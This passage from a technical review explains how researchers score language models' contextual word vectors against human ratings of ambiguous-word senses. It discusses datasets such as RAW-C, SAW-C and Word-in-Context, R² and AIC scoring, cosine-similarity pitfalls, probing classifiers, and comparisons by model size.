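A tokenizer may keep "oliva" whole but split another cue in two, so the two sentences of a pair can differ in length. For ten of the twelve models in the Spanish study, the most common difference was one token, and the largest was three or four. In Spanish, unlike in English, the extra tokens usually come after the noun, so the noun has the same position in both sentences.

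Tokenizers can also split the target word into pieces. The Spanish-only models used an average of 1.03 to 1.07 tokens per target noun, and the two multilingual models used about 1.27 because their vocabularies cover a hundred languages. A comparison between the two kinds of model therefore also compares whole-word vectors with averages of the vectors for a word's pieces.

### Word-in-Context and its yes-or-no labels

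Many researchers test models on much less controlled sentences. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2018, *WiC*) designed one of the most widely used sets, Word-in-Context, to replace the Stanford Contextual Word Similarity dataset. On the Stanford dataset, word2vec's fixed vectors correlate better with the average ratings (0.65) than a single rater does with the other raters (0.52).

Each item in Word-in-Context has two sentences that share a noun or verb, and the model must decide whether the word means the same thing in both. The answer is "no" for the "bed" of a river and the "bed" someone sleeps in, and "yes" for "air" in "air pollution" and "let in some air".

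The sentences are usage examples from three dictionaries, mainly WordNet, an electronic dictionary of English. A pair is labelled "yes" if the dictionary lists both sentences under the same sense. WordNet divides meanings finely, with more than 40 senses for the verb "run", so Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados removed pairs whose senses were closely related. People then agreed with the labels 80% of the time, compared with 57% on a sample of the removed pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

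This made the labels cleaner but removed many of the closely related senses. A graded scale is most useful for those senses because people's answers fall between "same" and "different".

The sentences match only in the target word. They differ in length, topic and sometimes the form of that word, as in "Justify the margins" and "The end justifies the means". Because "Justify" is the first word of its sentence, a decoder has no cue to its meaning when it processes the word.

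The loose control affects the scores. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados included a baseline that averages the word2vec vectors of each sentence's words and compares the two averages. It was right 58.7% of the time. BERT reached 65.5%, and ELMo, an older model that also produces vectors in context, reached 57.7%. Comparing whole sentences therefore closed more than half the gap between guessing and BERT's score.

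### Answering without the target word

Liu, McCarthy and Korhonen (2021), in *Measuring Context-Word Biases in Lexical Semantic Datasets*, tested how much the target word contributes. They hid it in both sentences, trained BERT on what was left, and asked people to do the same task. With the word hidden, BERT was right on 65% of the Word-in-Context pairs and people on 61%. To compare datasets, they calculated

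context bias = (score with the word hidden − score with no input) / (score with everything − score with no input)

A bias of 1 means that the target word adds nothing, and a bias of 0 means that the context is useless by itself. BERT's bias on Word-in-Context was close to 1, while people's was much lower.

AM²iCo, a related set that pairs English sentences with sentences in other languages, has published all the figures needed for this calculation. On its English and Chinese pairs, BERT scored 66% with the word hidden and 71% with the full input. If guessing gives 50%, its bias is (66 − 50)/(71 − 50), or 0.76. People gained much more from seeing the word, going from 69% to 87.9%, so their bias is (69 − 50)/(87.9 − 50), or 0.50.

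One item in Word-in-Context pairs "Google represents a new breed of entrepreneurs" with a sentence about a "breed" of tulip, and the correct answer is that the meanings are different. With the word hidden, one participant filled both gaps with "type" and answered "same", which is right for "type". After seeing "breed", the participant changed the answer to "different". BERT answered "different" for both words. In 7 of 11 cases where people had filled the gap with another suitable word, BERT's answer stayed the same when the word changed.

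Liu and colleagues recommend masking the target word as a check on any new dataset, and this would suit minimal pairs too. If the masked sentences "He saw a fruit ___" and "He saw a wooden ___" predicted the ratings for "bat" as well as the full sentences do, the vectors would be reflecting the cues and not the word.

The Word-in-Context sentences come from dictionaries, so a program can also find answers by looking them up. According to *WiC = TSV = WSD* (2021), searching WordNet for the sentences settles about half of the items. Guessing the rest gives 76.1% on the test set, while the best real system at the time scored 72.1%. Language models train on web text that probably includes these examples, so a high score may partly come from memorization.

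### How different is "different"?

A yes-or-no question also doesn't specify how fine a distinction the model should draw. *WiC is Not WSD* (Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "club" used for a social club and for a body that makes administrative decisions. Both are organized groups, so the label is "same", but a model can answer "different" without misunderstanding either sentence.

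To measure how often this happens, Zhou and colleagues built two new sets of pairs, one with coarse senses (20 words, 2,798 pairs) and one with WordNet's fine-grained senses (924 words, 1,185 pairs). They tested six openly available models, none from the current generation. Human annotators then reviewed a sample of 140 answers from the fine-grained set that had been scored as wrong. They judged that the model was right in 76 and had misread the word in only 19.

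The figure of 76 may be too high because the annotators, although they first labelled each pair themselves, read the model's explanation before judging its answer, and a fluent explanation can be persuasive. Also, 100 of the 140 cases had only one annotator.

When Zhou and colleagues gave the models a list of the possible senses, average accuracy rose from 67.7% to 71.9% on the fine set and from 74.9% to 81.0% on the coarse one. This result doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of the explanations. The list shows which distinctions count, but it also gives the word's possible meanings, so the gain may not come from the level of detail alone.

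Graded ratings avoid part of this problem. Someone who finds the two uses of "club" related but not identical can choose a point in the middle, and the average over 13 people reflects their differing judgments.

### Other languages

*XL-WiC* (2020) extends the Word-in-Context format to other languages, again with example sentences from dictionaries. Its quality varies widely. People are right on about 75% of the Japanese pairs and 76% of the Korean ones, but on 97% of the Farsi pairs, which an annotator had grouped by hand. In the German part, Liu and colleagues found that, on average, 87% of a word's examples have the same label. A model can therefore learn the usual label for each word and ignore the sentences.

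In *WiC Evaluation in Galician and Spanish*, Vázquez Abuín and Garcia (2025) examined two sets of sentence pairs assembled automatically from dictionaries, partly with machine translation. Three bilingual experts labelled 150 pairs in each language and agreed with one another on only 71% of the Galician pairs and 63% of the Spanish ones.

The researchers then made new test sets by hand, starting from 50 sentence pairs per language in which the target word has two different meanings. For each sentence in a pair, two experts each wrote a new sentence using the word with the same meaning. Combining the experts' sentences gives two pairs per word in which the meaning is the same and two in which it is different. After a further check, 172 Galician and 174 Spanish pairs remained.

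Classifiers that scored about 80% on the original Galician set fell to between 52% and 57% on the new one, hardly better than guessing. A simple rule that answers "same" when cosine similarity exceeds a threshold reached 75.7%. Vázquez Abuín and Garcia conclude that vectors in context are not enough to capture how a word's meaning varies.

The arithmetic of the classifier suggests another explanation. It takes the target word's vectors from the two sentences, a and b, and computes

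score = w · a + v · b + c

where w, v and c are values it learned in training. This adds one number for each sentence. It has no term that depends on a and b together, so it cannot check whether the two vectors resemble each other. In the new sets, every sentence appears in one "same" pair and one "different" pair (apart from the few pairs that the experts removed), so no property of a single sentence can reveal the answer. The classifier is bound to do badly, however good the vectors are.

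Its 80% on the original set must then come largely from clues in single sentences or words, like those Liu and colleagues found in German. Vázquez Abuín and Garcia mention that the classifier improved substantially when it was also given the cosine similarity, which fits this explanation.

Some newer sets cover more than one language. *False Friends or Cognates?*, by Vázquez Abuín, Camacho-Collados and Garcia, presents six that cover Galician, Portuguese and Spanish. Cognates and false friends are both words that look alike across languages, but only cognates share a meaning.

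### Different words, and sentences from a corpus

Like RAW-C, CoSimLex has graded ratings, but it compares two different words, such as "beach" and "seashore". People rated how similar the words are in each of two Wikipedia passages. It has 340 English pairs and smaller sets in Croatian, Slovene and Finnish. Only a model that uses context can predict how the ratings change between passages. But either word could be responsible for a change, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of context on one word.

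SemCor consists of 352 articles from the Brown Corpus, a standard collection of American texts, in which annotators marked the WordNet sense of every noun, verb, adjective and adverb. It covers thousands of senses in real sentences, but these are not minimal pairs, which differ only in the cue to meaning.

*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) uses 10,409 noun senses from it. To give every model some context, the study leaves out sentences of fewer than five tokens and target words that begin a sentence. These rules would still accept "bank" in "The bank of the river was muddy", where a decoder's only context for the word is "The".

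### When natural sentences and minimal pairs disagree

Nair, Srinivasan and Meylan (2020), in *Contextualized Word Embeddings Encode Aspects of Human-Like Word Sense Knowledge*, used SemCor and found that BERT treats homonyms differently from polysemes. Trott and Bergen, however, used RAW-C and found little or no difference.

Nair and colleagues chose 32 words with three to seven senses each. 105 students arranged a word's senses on a screen, placing related senses close together. For BERT, the researchers averaged the word's vectors over the SemCor sentences for each sense and measured the cosine distances between the averages. The rank correlation between the students' distances and BERT's was 0.57, compared with 0.06 for random arrangements. The researchers themselves then labelled the pairs of senses as homonymous or polysemous. BERT placed homonymous senses further apart than polysemous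 ones, as people did. For "table", the furniture and the place setting were closer to each other than either was to a table of data.

In RAW-C, the vectors from BERT and ELMo were further apart for different-sense pairs than for same-sense pairs. But this gap was not reliably larger for homonyms than for polysemes, although human ratings differed sharply between the two.

Trott and Bergen suggest that the type of sentence explains the conflict. In an ordinary sentence about a table of data, several words may point to that meaning of "table", whereas a RAW-C sentence has only one cue, which was enough for people but perhaps not for the models.

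The studies differ in other ways that could affect their results. Averaging over many sentences cancels out the peculiarities of each one, while RAW-C compares single occurrences. Unrelated meanings also tend to occur in texts on different subjects, so their averages could differ even in a model that merely blends a word with its neighbors. Nair and colleagues picked six of their 32 words because one sense stood apart from the others, which makes a difference easier to find.

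Haber and Poesio's 2021 study helps to decide between these explanations. Its short, handwritten sentences cover 28 polysemous nouns, some of which, such as "magazine", also have an unrelated meaning. The sentences are as artificial as those in RAW-C, and each vector comes from a single sentence, but everything after the noun changes, not just one word. On a scale where 1 means identical, people rated the similarity of unrelated meanings at 0.17 on average and of related senses at 0.73. The larger version of BERT ranked them in the same order, with average cosine similarities of 0.44 and 0.72.

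So BERT can separate homonymy from polysemy in artificial sentences without averaging. That favors a slightly different version of Trott and Bergen's explanation, in which the number of cues matters more than whether the sentence is natural.

Haber and Poesio also tested a baseline that averages the word2vec vectors of all the words in a sentence, and it didn't separate unrelated meanings (0.58) from related senses (0.55). BERT's result in their data is therefore unlikely to come only from similarity between neighboring words. Their study doesn't show whether this also holds for SemCor, where texts differ much more.

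If the number of cues is what matters, RAW-C underestimates how well models separate meanings in ordinary text, where more than one word usually indicates the meaning. But it can show the effect of a single word, which natural sentences cannot. Handwritten sets also depend on which words their writers think of, and Rivière and colleagues warn that people listing ambiguous words from memory may include too many homonyms and too few words with one meaning that is far more common than the others. They plan to add natural sentences for the nouns in SAW-C, which would allow both kinds of test on the same words.

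## From two vectors to a score for a model

Researchers reduce several hundred sentence pairs to one number per model, the disambiguation score. Rivière and colleagues did this for twelve Spanish and multilingual encoders, and Rivière and Trott for the Pythia decoders. The steps are nearly the same in both:

1. Run each sentence through the model on its own.
2. At every layer, take the target word's vector. If the tokenizer split the word, average the vectors of its tokens.
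3. For each sentence pair, compute the cosine distance between the two vectors. A model with 24 layers gives 24 distances per pair.
4. For each layer, fit a straight line that predicts the relatedness norms from that layer's distances.
5. Record the line's R², the share of the variance in the norms that the distances explain.
6. Keep the highest R² of any layer.

The line in step 4 has the form

predicted rating = b₀ + b₁ × distance

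with b₀ and b₁ chosen to make the squared errors as small as possible. Then

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences between the ratings and their average)

An R² of 0 means that the line does no better than guessing the average rating every time, and an R² of 1 means that it predicts every rating exactly. One line has to fit every word's pairs, so a model gets a lower R² if its distances for "lamb" are on a different scale from its distances for "bat", even when it orders each word's pairs correctly.

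### A worked example

The distances and ratings below are invented examples for the six "bat" pairs at one layer of one model. Ratings range from 0 (unrelated) to 4 (same meaning).

| Pair of cues | Sense | Distance | Rating | Predicted rating | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fruit, furry | same | 0.10 | 3.8 | 3.0 | +0.8 |
| wooden, baseball | same | 0.20 | 3.4 | 2.0 | +1.4 |
| fruit, wooden | different | 0.15 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −2.0 |
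| furry, wooden | different | 0.30 | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| fruit, baseball | different | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| furry, baseball | different | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.0 | +0.1 |

The best-fitting line is rating = 4 − 10 × distance. The squared errors add up to 6.66. The average rating is 1.5, and the squared differences from it add up to 13.66, so R² = 1 − 6.66/13.66 = 0.51. Most of the squared error comes from "fruit" and "wooden", which the model puts too close together.

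R² is the same whether the line slopes down or up. The averaging model described earlier, which blends "bat" with its cue, puts same-sense pairs further apart than different-sense pairs. With these six ratings it would still get an R² of 0.14, from a line that slopes the wrong way. Anyone who reports a low R² should also check the slope.

### Rank correlation, AIC and the expected layer

Instead of R², some researchers report the same rank correlation that measures agreement between raters. In the invented example it is −0.83, compared with −0.72 for the ordinary correlation. Both are negative because people give lower ratings to pairs that are further apart. The rank correlation is stronger because only one pair, "fruit" and "wooden", is out of order, and the size of that error in rating points does not affect it.

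Rank correlation is also the same for cosine distance and for the angle itself, which a few researchers prefer, because both put the pairs in the same order. Ordinary correlation may differ between the two, because cosine distance grows roughly with the square of the angle when angles are small. The distance is 0.015 at 10 degrees and 0.060 at 20. The choice of correlation seems to matter little in practice. For BETO, a Spanish version of BERT with 12 layers, Rivière and colleagues found an ordinary correlation of −0.60 and a rank correlation of −0.61 at the best layer. On RAW-C, Trott and Bergen reported rank correlations of −0.58 for BERT and −0.53 for ELMo.

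Researchers can also leave out the ratings and ask how well the distances predict whether a pair is same-sense or different-sense. Rivière and colleagues fitted a logistic regression for each layer of BETO, which turns a distance into a probability that the senses are the same. They compared the layers by the Akaike information criterion,

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

where k is the number of values the regression has to estimate and L is the probability it gives to the correct labels. A lower AIC is better. The term 2k penalizes complicated regressions, but here every layer's regression has the same k, so the comparison depends only on L.

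The best layer depended on the measure. AIC was best at layer 6, where the gap between the average distances of same-sense and different-sense pairs was also largest. R² was highest at layer 12 (0.36), but it had already reached 0.35 at layer 7.

To get a good AIC, a layer has to cleanly separate same-sense pairs from different-sense pairs. "Marinated lamb" and "baby lamb" count as different, just like "furry bat" and "wooden bat", so placing the two lambs closer together than the two bats doesn't improve AIC. To get a high R², a layer has to place the lambs closer together, because people rated them as more related. AIC is better for testing whether a model separates senses, and R² for testing whether it captures degrees of relatedness.

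Picking one best layer can be misleading when several are almost as good. The expected layer avoids this by measuring where in the model the improvement happens. For each layer ℓ, the researcher fits a regression on the distances from layers 1 to ℓ together and notes how much the score improves over the regression without layer ℓ. Call that improvement Δ(ℓ). For a model with N layers,

expected layer = [1 × Δ(1) + 2 × Δ(2) + … + N × Δ(N)] / [Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(N)]

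Suppose a three-layer model reaches an R² of 0.20 with layer 1, 0.30 with layers 1 and 2, and 0.35 with all three. The improvements are 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, and the expected layer is (0.20 + 0.20 + 0.15)/0.35, or about 1.6.

For BETO, the expected layer was 3.6 for predicting same or different sense and 3.4 for predicting relatedness. Both are far below the best single layers, 6 and 12 respectively, because the later layers added little. The order of the calculation also lowers the expected layer, since layer 1 gets credit for any information it shares with layer 7. The expected layer shows where useful information appears but not how much there is, so it cannot replace R² for ranking models.

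### Choosing the best layer

Step 6 uses the same sentence pairs to choose the layer and to score it. Each layer's R² depends partly on which words happen to be in the dataset, so the highest R² across layers tends to be too high. Pythia-410M has 24 layers and Pythia-14M has 6, so the larger model has more chances to get a high R² by luck.

*Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026), which compares models' vectors with people's brain activity, describes the same problem. In that study, models with more parameters tended to have more layers (a correlation of 0.94), so picking the highest score across layers could make larger models look better even if their vectors were no closer to the brain data. To prevent this, the researchers split the people into five groups, chose the layer using four groups and scored it on the fifth.

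The same fix would work for ambiguous words if researchers split the data by word. Splitting by sentence pair would not be enough, because the six pairs for "bat" are made from the same four sentences, so one sentence could affect both the choice of layer and that layer's score.

The bias is probably small. Neighboring layers have similar vectors, so 24 layers offer far fewer than 24 independent chances. With the 504 pairs of the Pythia study, an R² of 0.5 has a standard error of roughly 0.03, or somewhat more because the pairs are not independent, and the bias should be about that size. That is too small to explain the gap between Pythia-410M (0.52) and Pythia-14M (0.15), but it could change the order of models as close as Pythia-6.9B (0.60) and Pythia-12B (about 0.57).

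*The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a study of how models represent correctness, compared ordinary cross-validation with a stricter version that chooses settings and scores them on separate data. The ordinary scores were 0.005 higher for one model and 0.026 lower for another. This is only weak evidence that ordinary cross-validation doesn't inflate scores much, because the stricter version searched over the number of dimensions to keep but not over the layers.

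Rivière and Trott made a related choice when they followed the Pythia models through training. They chose the layer that was best at the end of training and tracked its R² over time. Using the best layer at each point in training instead gave nearly the same curves, with correlations between 0.96 and 1. However, both methods choose the layer using the same pairs that they score.

### Comparing a model with people

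Models are usually compared with human agreement, which is a rank correlation of 0.79 for RAW-C and 0.77 for the Spanish set. At its best layer, BETO reached 0.61, lower than about 95% of the Spanish raters. In the Pythia study, the human benchmark was an R² of 0.64, and no model reached it.

A model could score higher than 0.64. A single person's ratings include slips and quirks that lower their correlation with the group. A model has to predict the group's average, in which many of these slips cancel out, so it can do better than a typical member of the group.

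If raters differ only through independent errors of similar size, a model that predicted the typical judgment perfectly would correlate with the RAW-C norms at about 0.98, which is an R² of about 0.96. This rough estimate is based on about 13 raters per pair and a correlation of 0.79 between one rater and the rest. A model with an R² of 0.64 would then match a typical student but leave about a third of the predictable variance unexplained.

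GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, has already passed the benchmark. Rivière and colleagues gave it the instructions that the Spanish raters had read and asked it to rate each pair. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the human averages, slightly above the 0.77 for people. The model cannot have memorized the ratings, because nobody had published them yet. But the score measures the model's answers to a prompt, not the cosine distances between its vectors, which OpenAI does not release.

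### Random and systematic errors

Two models can have the same R² and make very different errors. One model's errors may be random, while another may put all same-sense pairs a little too far apart and all different-sense pairs a little too close together. Only the second model's errors have a pattern that a researcher could try to explain.

We can find out by sorting the errors by type of pair. In the invented example, people rated both same-sense pairs higher than the line predicts. Trott and Bergen found this pattern in real data when they predicted the RAW-C ratings from BERT's and ELMo's distances together. Their predictions were too low for same-sense uses and too high for different-sense homonyms.

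They also compared the distances with a much simpler predictor, dictionary labels (same or different sense, homonym or polyseme). The distances from both models explained 37% of the variance in the ratings, the labels alone explained 66%, and labels and distances together explained 71%. In Spanish, the same-or-different label alone explained 61% of the variance and BETO's distances 36%. BETO looks like a poor rater against the human benchmark, and a yes-or-no label captures most of what its distances miss.

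### Vectors that mostly point the same way

All of these scores start from cosine distance, to which researchers have raised several objections. The oldest is anisotropy, the tendency of vectors to point in similar directions. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured it in each layer of BERT, ELMo and GPT-2 as the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words, which would be 0 if the vectors pointed in all directions equally. In GPT-2 the average was already about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, and it was much higher in the last layer.

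If two uses of "bat" have a similarity of 0.95 in a layer where random words average 0.99, their vectors are less alike than those of an average pair of random words. Ethayarajh corrects for this by subtracting the average similarity of random words in the same layer.

That correction doesn't change R². If every distance in a layer shifts by the same amount, the fitted line shifts with them and fits equally well, so rankings by R² stay the same.

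Anisotropy can also change the distances relative to one another. In the toy model from the beginning, "furry bat" was (3, 1), "wooden bat" was (1, 3) and "fruit bat" was (4, 2). The furry and wooden bats were 0.40 apart, and the furry and fruit bats 0.01. Adding a third entry of 10 to all three vectors shrinks these distances to 0.036 and 0.008, so the first is now less than 5 times as large as the second, down from 40 times. A change like this can alter R² and therefore the ranking of models. Subtracting the average vector of many words from each vector before computing distances corrects this by removing whatever the vectors have in common.

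### A few dominant dimensions

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced anisotropy to a few dimensions of the vectors. They calculated how much each of the 768 dimensions contributed to the cosine similarity of 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens in the language models BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. In one late layer of XLNet, a single dimension contributed more than 99% of the similarity.

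These dimensions also determine which pairs look similar. After the researchers removed the most dominant dimension from BERT's layer 11, the new similarities explained less than 5% of the variance in the old ones. In GPT-2's last layer, the figure was 82% after they removed one dimension and 23% after they removed three. The early layers did not have this problem.

This is a problem because the models mostly don't rely on the dominant dimensions to predict words. Timkey and van Schijndel set one dimension at a time to zero and measured how much the model's word predictions changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the dominant dimensions made almost no difference. The mismatch was milder in BERT. The dominant dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text, which have little to do with meaning.

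This objection does threaten rankings, because the problem varies across models and layers. It can also change which layer looks best. Late layers did poorly on word-similarity tests before a correction, but about as well as the middle layers after it. The late-layer convergence that Scott and colleagues measured in GPT-2 could be partly an effect of these dimensions.

The most successful correction was standardization, which subtracts each dimension's average and divides by its standard deviation, so that no dimension counts for more than the others. It brought the similarities closer to human judgments in nearly all layers. Subtracting the average alone was not enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions also vary widely.

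This problem probably affects minimal pairs less than the random pairs in this study. Both sentences in a minimal pair have the same target word in the same position, so a dimension that tracks position should have about the same value in both. But that dimension would still shrink the distances, and researchers could easily recompute their scores with standardized vectors to see whether the ranking of models changes.

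### Distances that depend on the training recipe

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, raise a more basic problem. They studied simple recommendation models, which predict whether someone will like a film from the dot product of a vector for the person and a vector for the film. Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine similarity is 0. If we divide the second entry of every film by 3 and multiply the second entry of every person by 3, the dot product of each person and film stays the same, so the predictions don't change. But the two films are now (1, 1/3) and (1, −1/3), and their cosine similarity is 0.8.

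Whether a model can be rescaled like this depends on regularization, the penalty that developers add in training to keep a model from fitting its data too closely. With one common penalty, all the rescaled versions are equally good solutions, so the similarities are arbitrary. With another, there is only one solution, but its similarities may not match what people mean by similar.

Language models also finish by taking the dot product of a token's final vector with a vector for each possible next token. Steck and colleagues expect deep models to have the same problem or a worse one, because their developers combine several kinds of regularization, but they tested only the simple models. If they are right, two language models that make identical predictions could get different disambiguation scores, which would affect rankings as well as raw distances. How often this happens in practice is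 unknown.

In a reply titled *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, Bouhsine (2026) argues that the problem comes from the training, not the cosine. If all vectors are held at length 1 during training, as they are in many models that embed whole sentences, they can no longer be rescaled freely. Scaling them to length 1 afterwards does not help, because the stretching has already changed their directions. Bouhsine accepts that the warning applies to deep networks trained without this constraint, which include the usual BERT and GPT models.

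Standardization does more than scale a vector's length. If training has stretched a dimension threefold, its standard deviation is also three times as large, and dividing by it cancels the stretch. This works only if the stretch runs along the dimensions in which the model stores its vectors. Training can also rotate the vectors, which mixes the dimensions, and standardization then undoes only part of the distortion. Steck and colleagues suggest measuring similarity in the original data space instead. For a language model, the closest equivalent is to compare the words it predicts after each sentence.

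### Information that cosine distance misses

The most recent objection is that a model's vectors can contain distinctions that their cosine distances don't show. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) studied pairs of words in Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. Antonyms such as "happy" and "sad" are known to be hard to tell apart from synonyms, because they occur in the same contexts and so get similar vectors. In all three models, cosine similarity barely distinguished antonyms from synonyms beyond the first layer.

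They then trained a probing classifier, a small model that takes a vector and predicts a label, in this case the relation between two words. Using vectors from each model's best layer, it identified 68% of the antonyms in Pythia-70M, 73% in GPT-2 and 98% in Llama 3.1. On this task, the classifier ranked the three models clearly, whereas their cosine similarities looked much the same.

The comparison is not quite fair to cosine similarity. The classifier used vectors from sentences such as "The word happy relates to sad", averaged over all the tokens. Diera and Scherp left these sentences out of the cosine measurements, so some of the gap may come from the missing context.

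Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, made the comparison on identical vectors. They had three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters hold conversations based on 30 invented characters, and tried to recognize the character from a vector. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the results were:

| Model | Cosine similarity to labelled examples | Probing classifier |
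|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.56 | 0.73 |

Cosine similarity understated the performance of all three models compared with the classifier, and the standard corrections for anisotropy did not eliminate the difference. Both methods ranked the models in the same order, but three models are too few to rely on that agreement.

Sun and colleagues also computed cosine similarity using only the ten directions that mattered most to the classifier, which closed much of the gap. Using the ten directions in which the vectors varied most gave slightly worse results than using the full vectors. Cosine similarity depends mostly on the directions with large values, but the information about the characters was in other directions.

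For single sentences labelled by sentiment, the gap between the two methods was small, and keeping only the classifier's directions did not reliably help. The short sentences in RAW-C are more like these than like long conversations, so cosine distance may miss less there. Making the same comparison on RAW-C would be the most direct test of this objection, but nobody has done it.

### What a probing classifier adds, and what it can learn by itself

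The simplest probing classifier learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each entry of a vector. Unlike cosine distance, it can give a large weight to an entry that carries the sense and ignore one that tracks position, so a dominant dimension is less of a problem.

Engineers have long trained systems on labelled examples to identify a word's sense. *Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation* (Loureiro, Pilehvar and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of doing this with BERT. The first averages the vectors of a few examples of each sense and assigns a new sentence to the sense with the nearest average. The second, fine-tuning, continues training BERT itself on the task. Averaging worked well with only three examples per sense, and more examples added little. It also worked better than fine-tuning when one sense was much more common than the others.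 Because averaging leaves BERT unchanged, its success is better evidence of what BERT had already learned.

Because a probing classifier's weights are fitted to data, it can overfit. A BERT vector has 768 entries, and each word in RAW-C has only four sentences. With that many weights, a classifier can separate almost any four vectors into any two groups, including meaningless ones. A perfect score on the sentences it learned from is therefore not evidence that the vectors distinguish the word's meanings, so researchers have to test the classifier on new sentences.

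Even when a classifier labels new sentences correctly, the classifier rather than the model may have done the disambiguation. The averaging model never selects a sense, but its vectors have a large animal entry when the neighboring word is "furry" and a large sport entry when it is "baseball". A classifier trained on these two sentences could learn to compare the entries, and would then label "hairy bat" and "softball bat" correctly too.

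Controls can rule out some of this. When Sun and colleagues shuffled the labels, their classifier's score fell to exactly 0.5, so it was not finding a pattern where none existed. Diera and Scherp used different words for training and testing, so that the classifier could not memorize which words have opposites. Antonymy is still an awkward test of context. In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, a baseline with fixed vectors did better on antonyms than three language models, probably because antonymy depends so much on which two words are involved.

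None of these controls shows that the model uses the information. Diera and Scherp tried to get closer to showing this by changing Llama's vectors for unrelated words. They added features associated with a relation, and the classifier switched to that relation in many cases, with a net gain of 79 percentage points for antonymy. But they measured the classifier's answers, not the words Llama would produce next, and they make no claim about those words. To show that a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change it inside the model and see whether the model's predictions change, as Timkey and van Schijndel did when they set dimensions to zero.

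## How models compare by size, family and layer

When Trott and Bergen released RAW-C in 2021, BERT did slightly better on it than ELMo (rank correlations of 0.58 and 0.53, against 0.79 for the average student). The comparison doesn't show why, because the models differ in several ways. BERT is a transformer, while ELMo is a recurrent network, which processes a sentence one word at a time in each direction. Different teams built them, using different training text and different numbers of parameters (the values a model learns in training). Any of these differences could account for the 0.05 gap.

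Trott and Bergen found that adding ELMo's distances to a regression that already included the dictionary labels and BERT's distances improved its predictions of the ratings. Although ELMo scored lower than BERT, its distances contained some information about the ratings that BERT's did not.

To test whether a model's size, training text, architecture, tokenizer or language matters, researchers need models that differ in that one factor and little else, and such models are rare. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that the available models are not a representative sample of possible ones, because companies and research groups build them for their own purposes. He names Pythia and OLMo 2 as two families that researchers can still use for this kind of work.

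### Twelve Spanish encoders

Rivière and colleagues scored twelve encoders on SAW-C, the Spanish set. The models come from the BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT families and have between 5 million and 355 million parameters. Ten were trained only on Spanish text.

Larger models tended to get a higher R², and the largest, a RoBERTa model, had the highest, though no model matched the human benchmark. The RoBERTa model was also trained on about 135 billion words, roughly 45 times as many as the Spanish BERT and ALBERT models, and it uses a different kind of tokenizer, so its lead could come from its size, its training text or its tokenizer.

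The five ALBERT models are a better test of size because they share their training text, tokenizer and training task. They range from 5 million to 223 million parameters. The score rose from the smallest model to the second smallest, which has 12 million. Beyond that, Rivière and colleagues found no clear, consistent gain, although the largest model has 18 times as many parameters as the second smallest.

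The effect of size mostly disappeared in ALBERT, the one family where other differences were controlled. This may not apply to other families. ALBERT, unusually, reuses a single set of weights in all its layers, so extra parameters make the layers wider without giving each one a distinct function. Three billion words of training text may also be too little for the larger models to benefit from their size.

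The two multilingual models did no better than Spanish-only models with far fewer parameters. One has 178 million parameters and covers 104 languages, and the other has 278 million and covers 100. Covering so many languages may leave less capacity for Spanish, but the study design can't confirm this, because it is not known how much Spanish text each of these models was trained on, and the multilingual models' tokenizers split the Spanish nouns into pieces more often.

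The ranking also depends on the final full stop discussed earlier. *Bidirectional Transformer Representations of (Spanish) Ambiguous Words in Context* (Rivière, Beatty-Martínez and Trott, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reported that BETO, with 110 million parameters, performed best when the sentences had no full stop. With the full stop added, the RoBERTa model ranked first and BETO's best layer moved from 7 to 12.

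Rivière and colleagues then ran English versions of most of these models on RAW-C. Each tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a rise of about 0.2 in R² (standard error 0.03), a clearer relationship than in Spanish. Multilingual models again did worse than their size would predict, though there were only a few. Larger encoders, as their developers released them, matched the ratings better, but the English models also differ in training text and recipe, so this result doesn't establish that adding parameters was the cause.

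### Rise and plateau, rise and fall

Models with 4, 12 and 24 layers are hard to compare layer by layer, so Rivière and colleagues divided each layer's number by the model's total number of layers, so that layer 6 of 12 and layer 12 of 24 both become 0.5. Rivière and colleagues then averaged the R² at each relative depth within each family.

In the BERT and RoBERTa families, the score rose through the early layers and then stayed about level, a pattern called "rise and plateau". In BETO, a typical case, the score barely changed after layer 7. In the ALBERT family, the score rose and then dropped substantially in the final layers, a pattern called "rise and fall".

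Many researchers take vectors only from the last layer. This barely lowers a BERT model's results, but it makes an ALBERT model look worse than it is. Marques and colleagues designed their toolkit to report every layer so that a peak in the middle layers would not go unnoticed.

ALBERT's reused weights may explain why its layers behave differently, since all five ALBERT models reuse weights and none of the other seven do. But Rivière and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance, and it covers only three families. English models showed the same two patterns more weakly. The difference may therefore come from the family, the language, or partly from chance.

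### Nine Pythia models with the same training text

The Pythia models come closest to a controlled test of size. Rivière and Trott tested nine of these decoders, ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. All nine were trained on the same text, about 300 billion tokens, so the amount and content of the data cannot explain differences in their scores.

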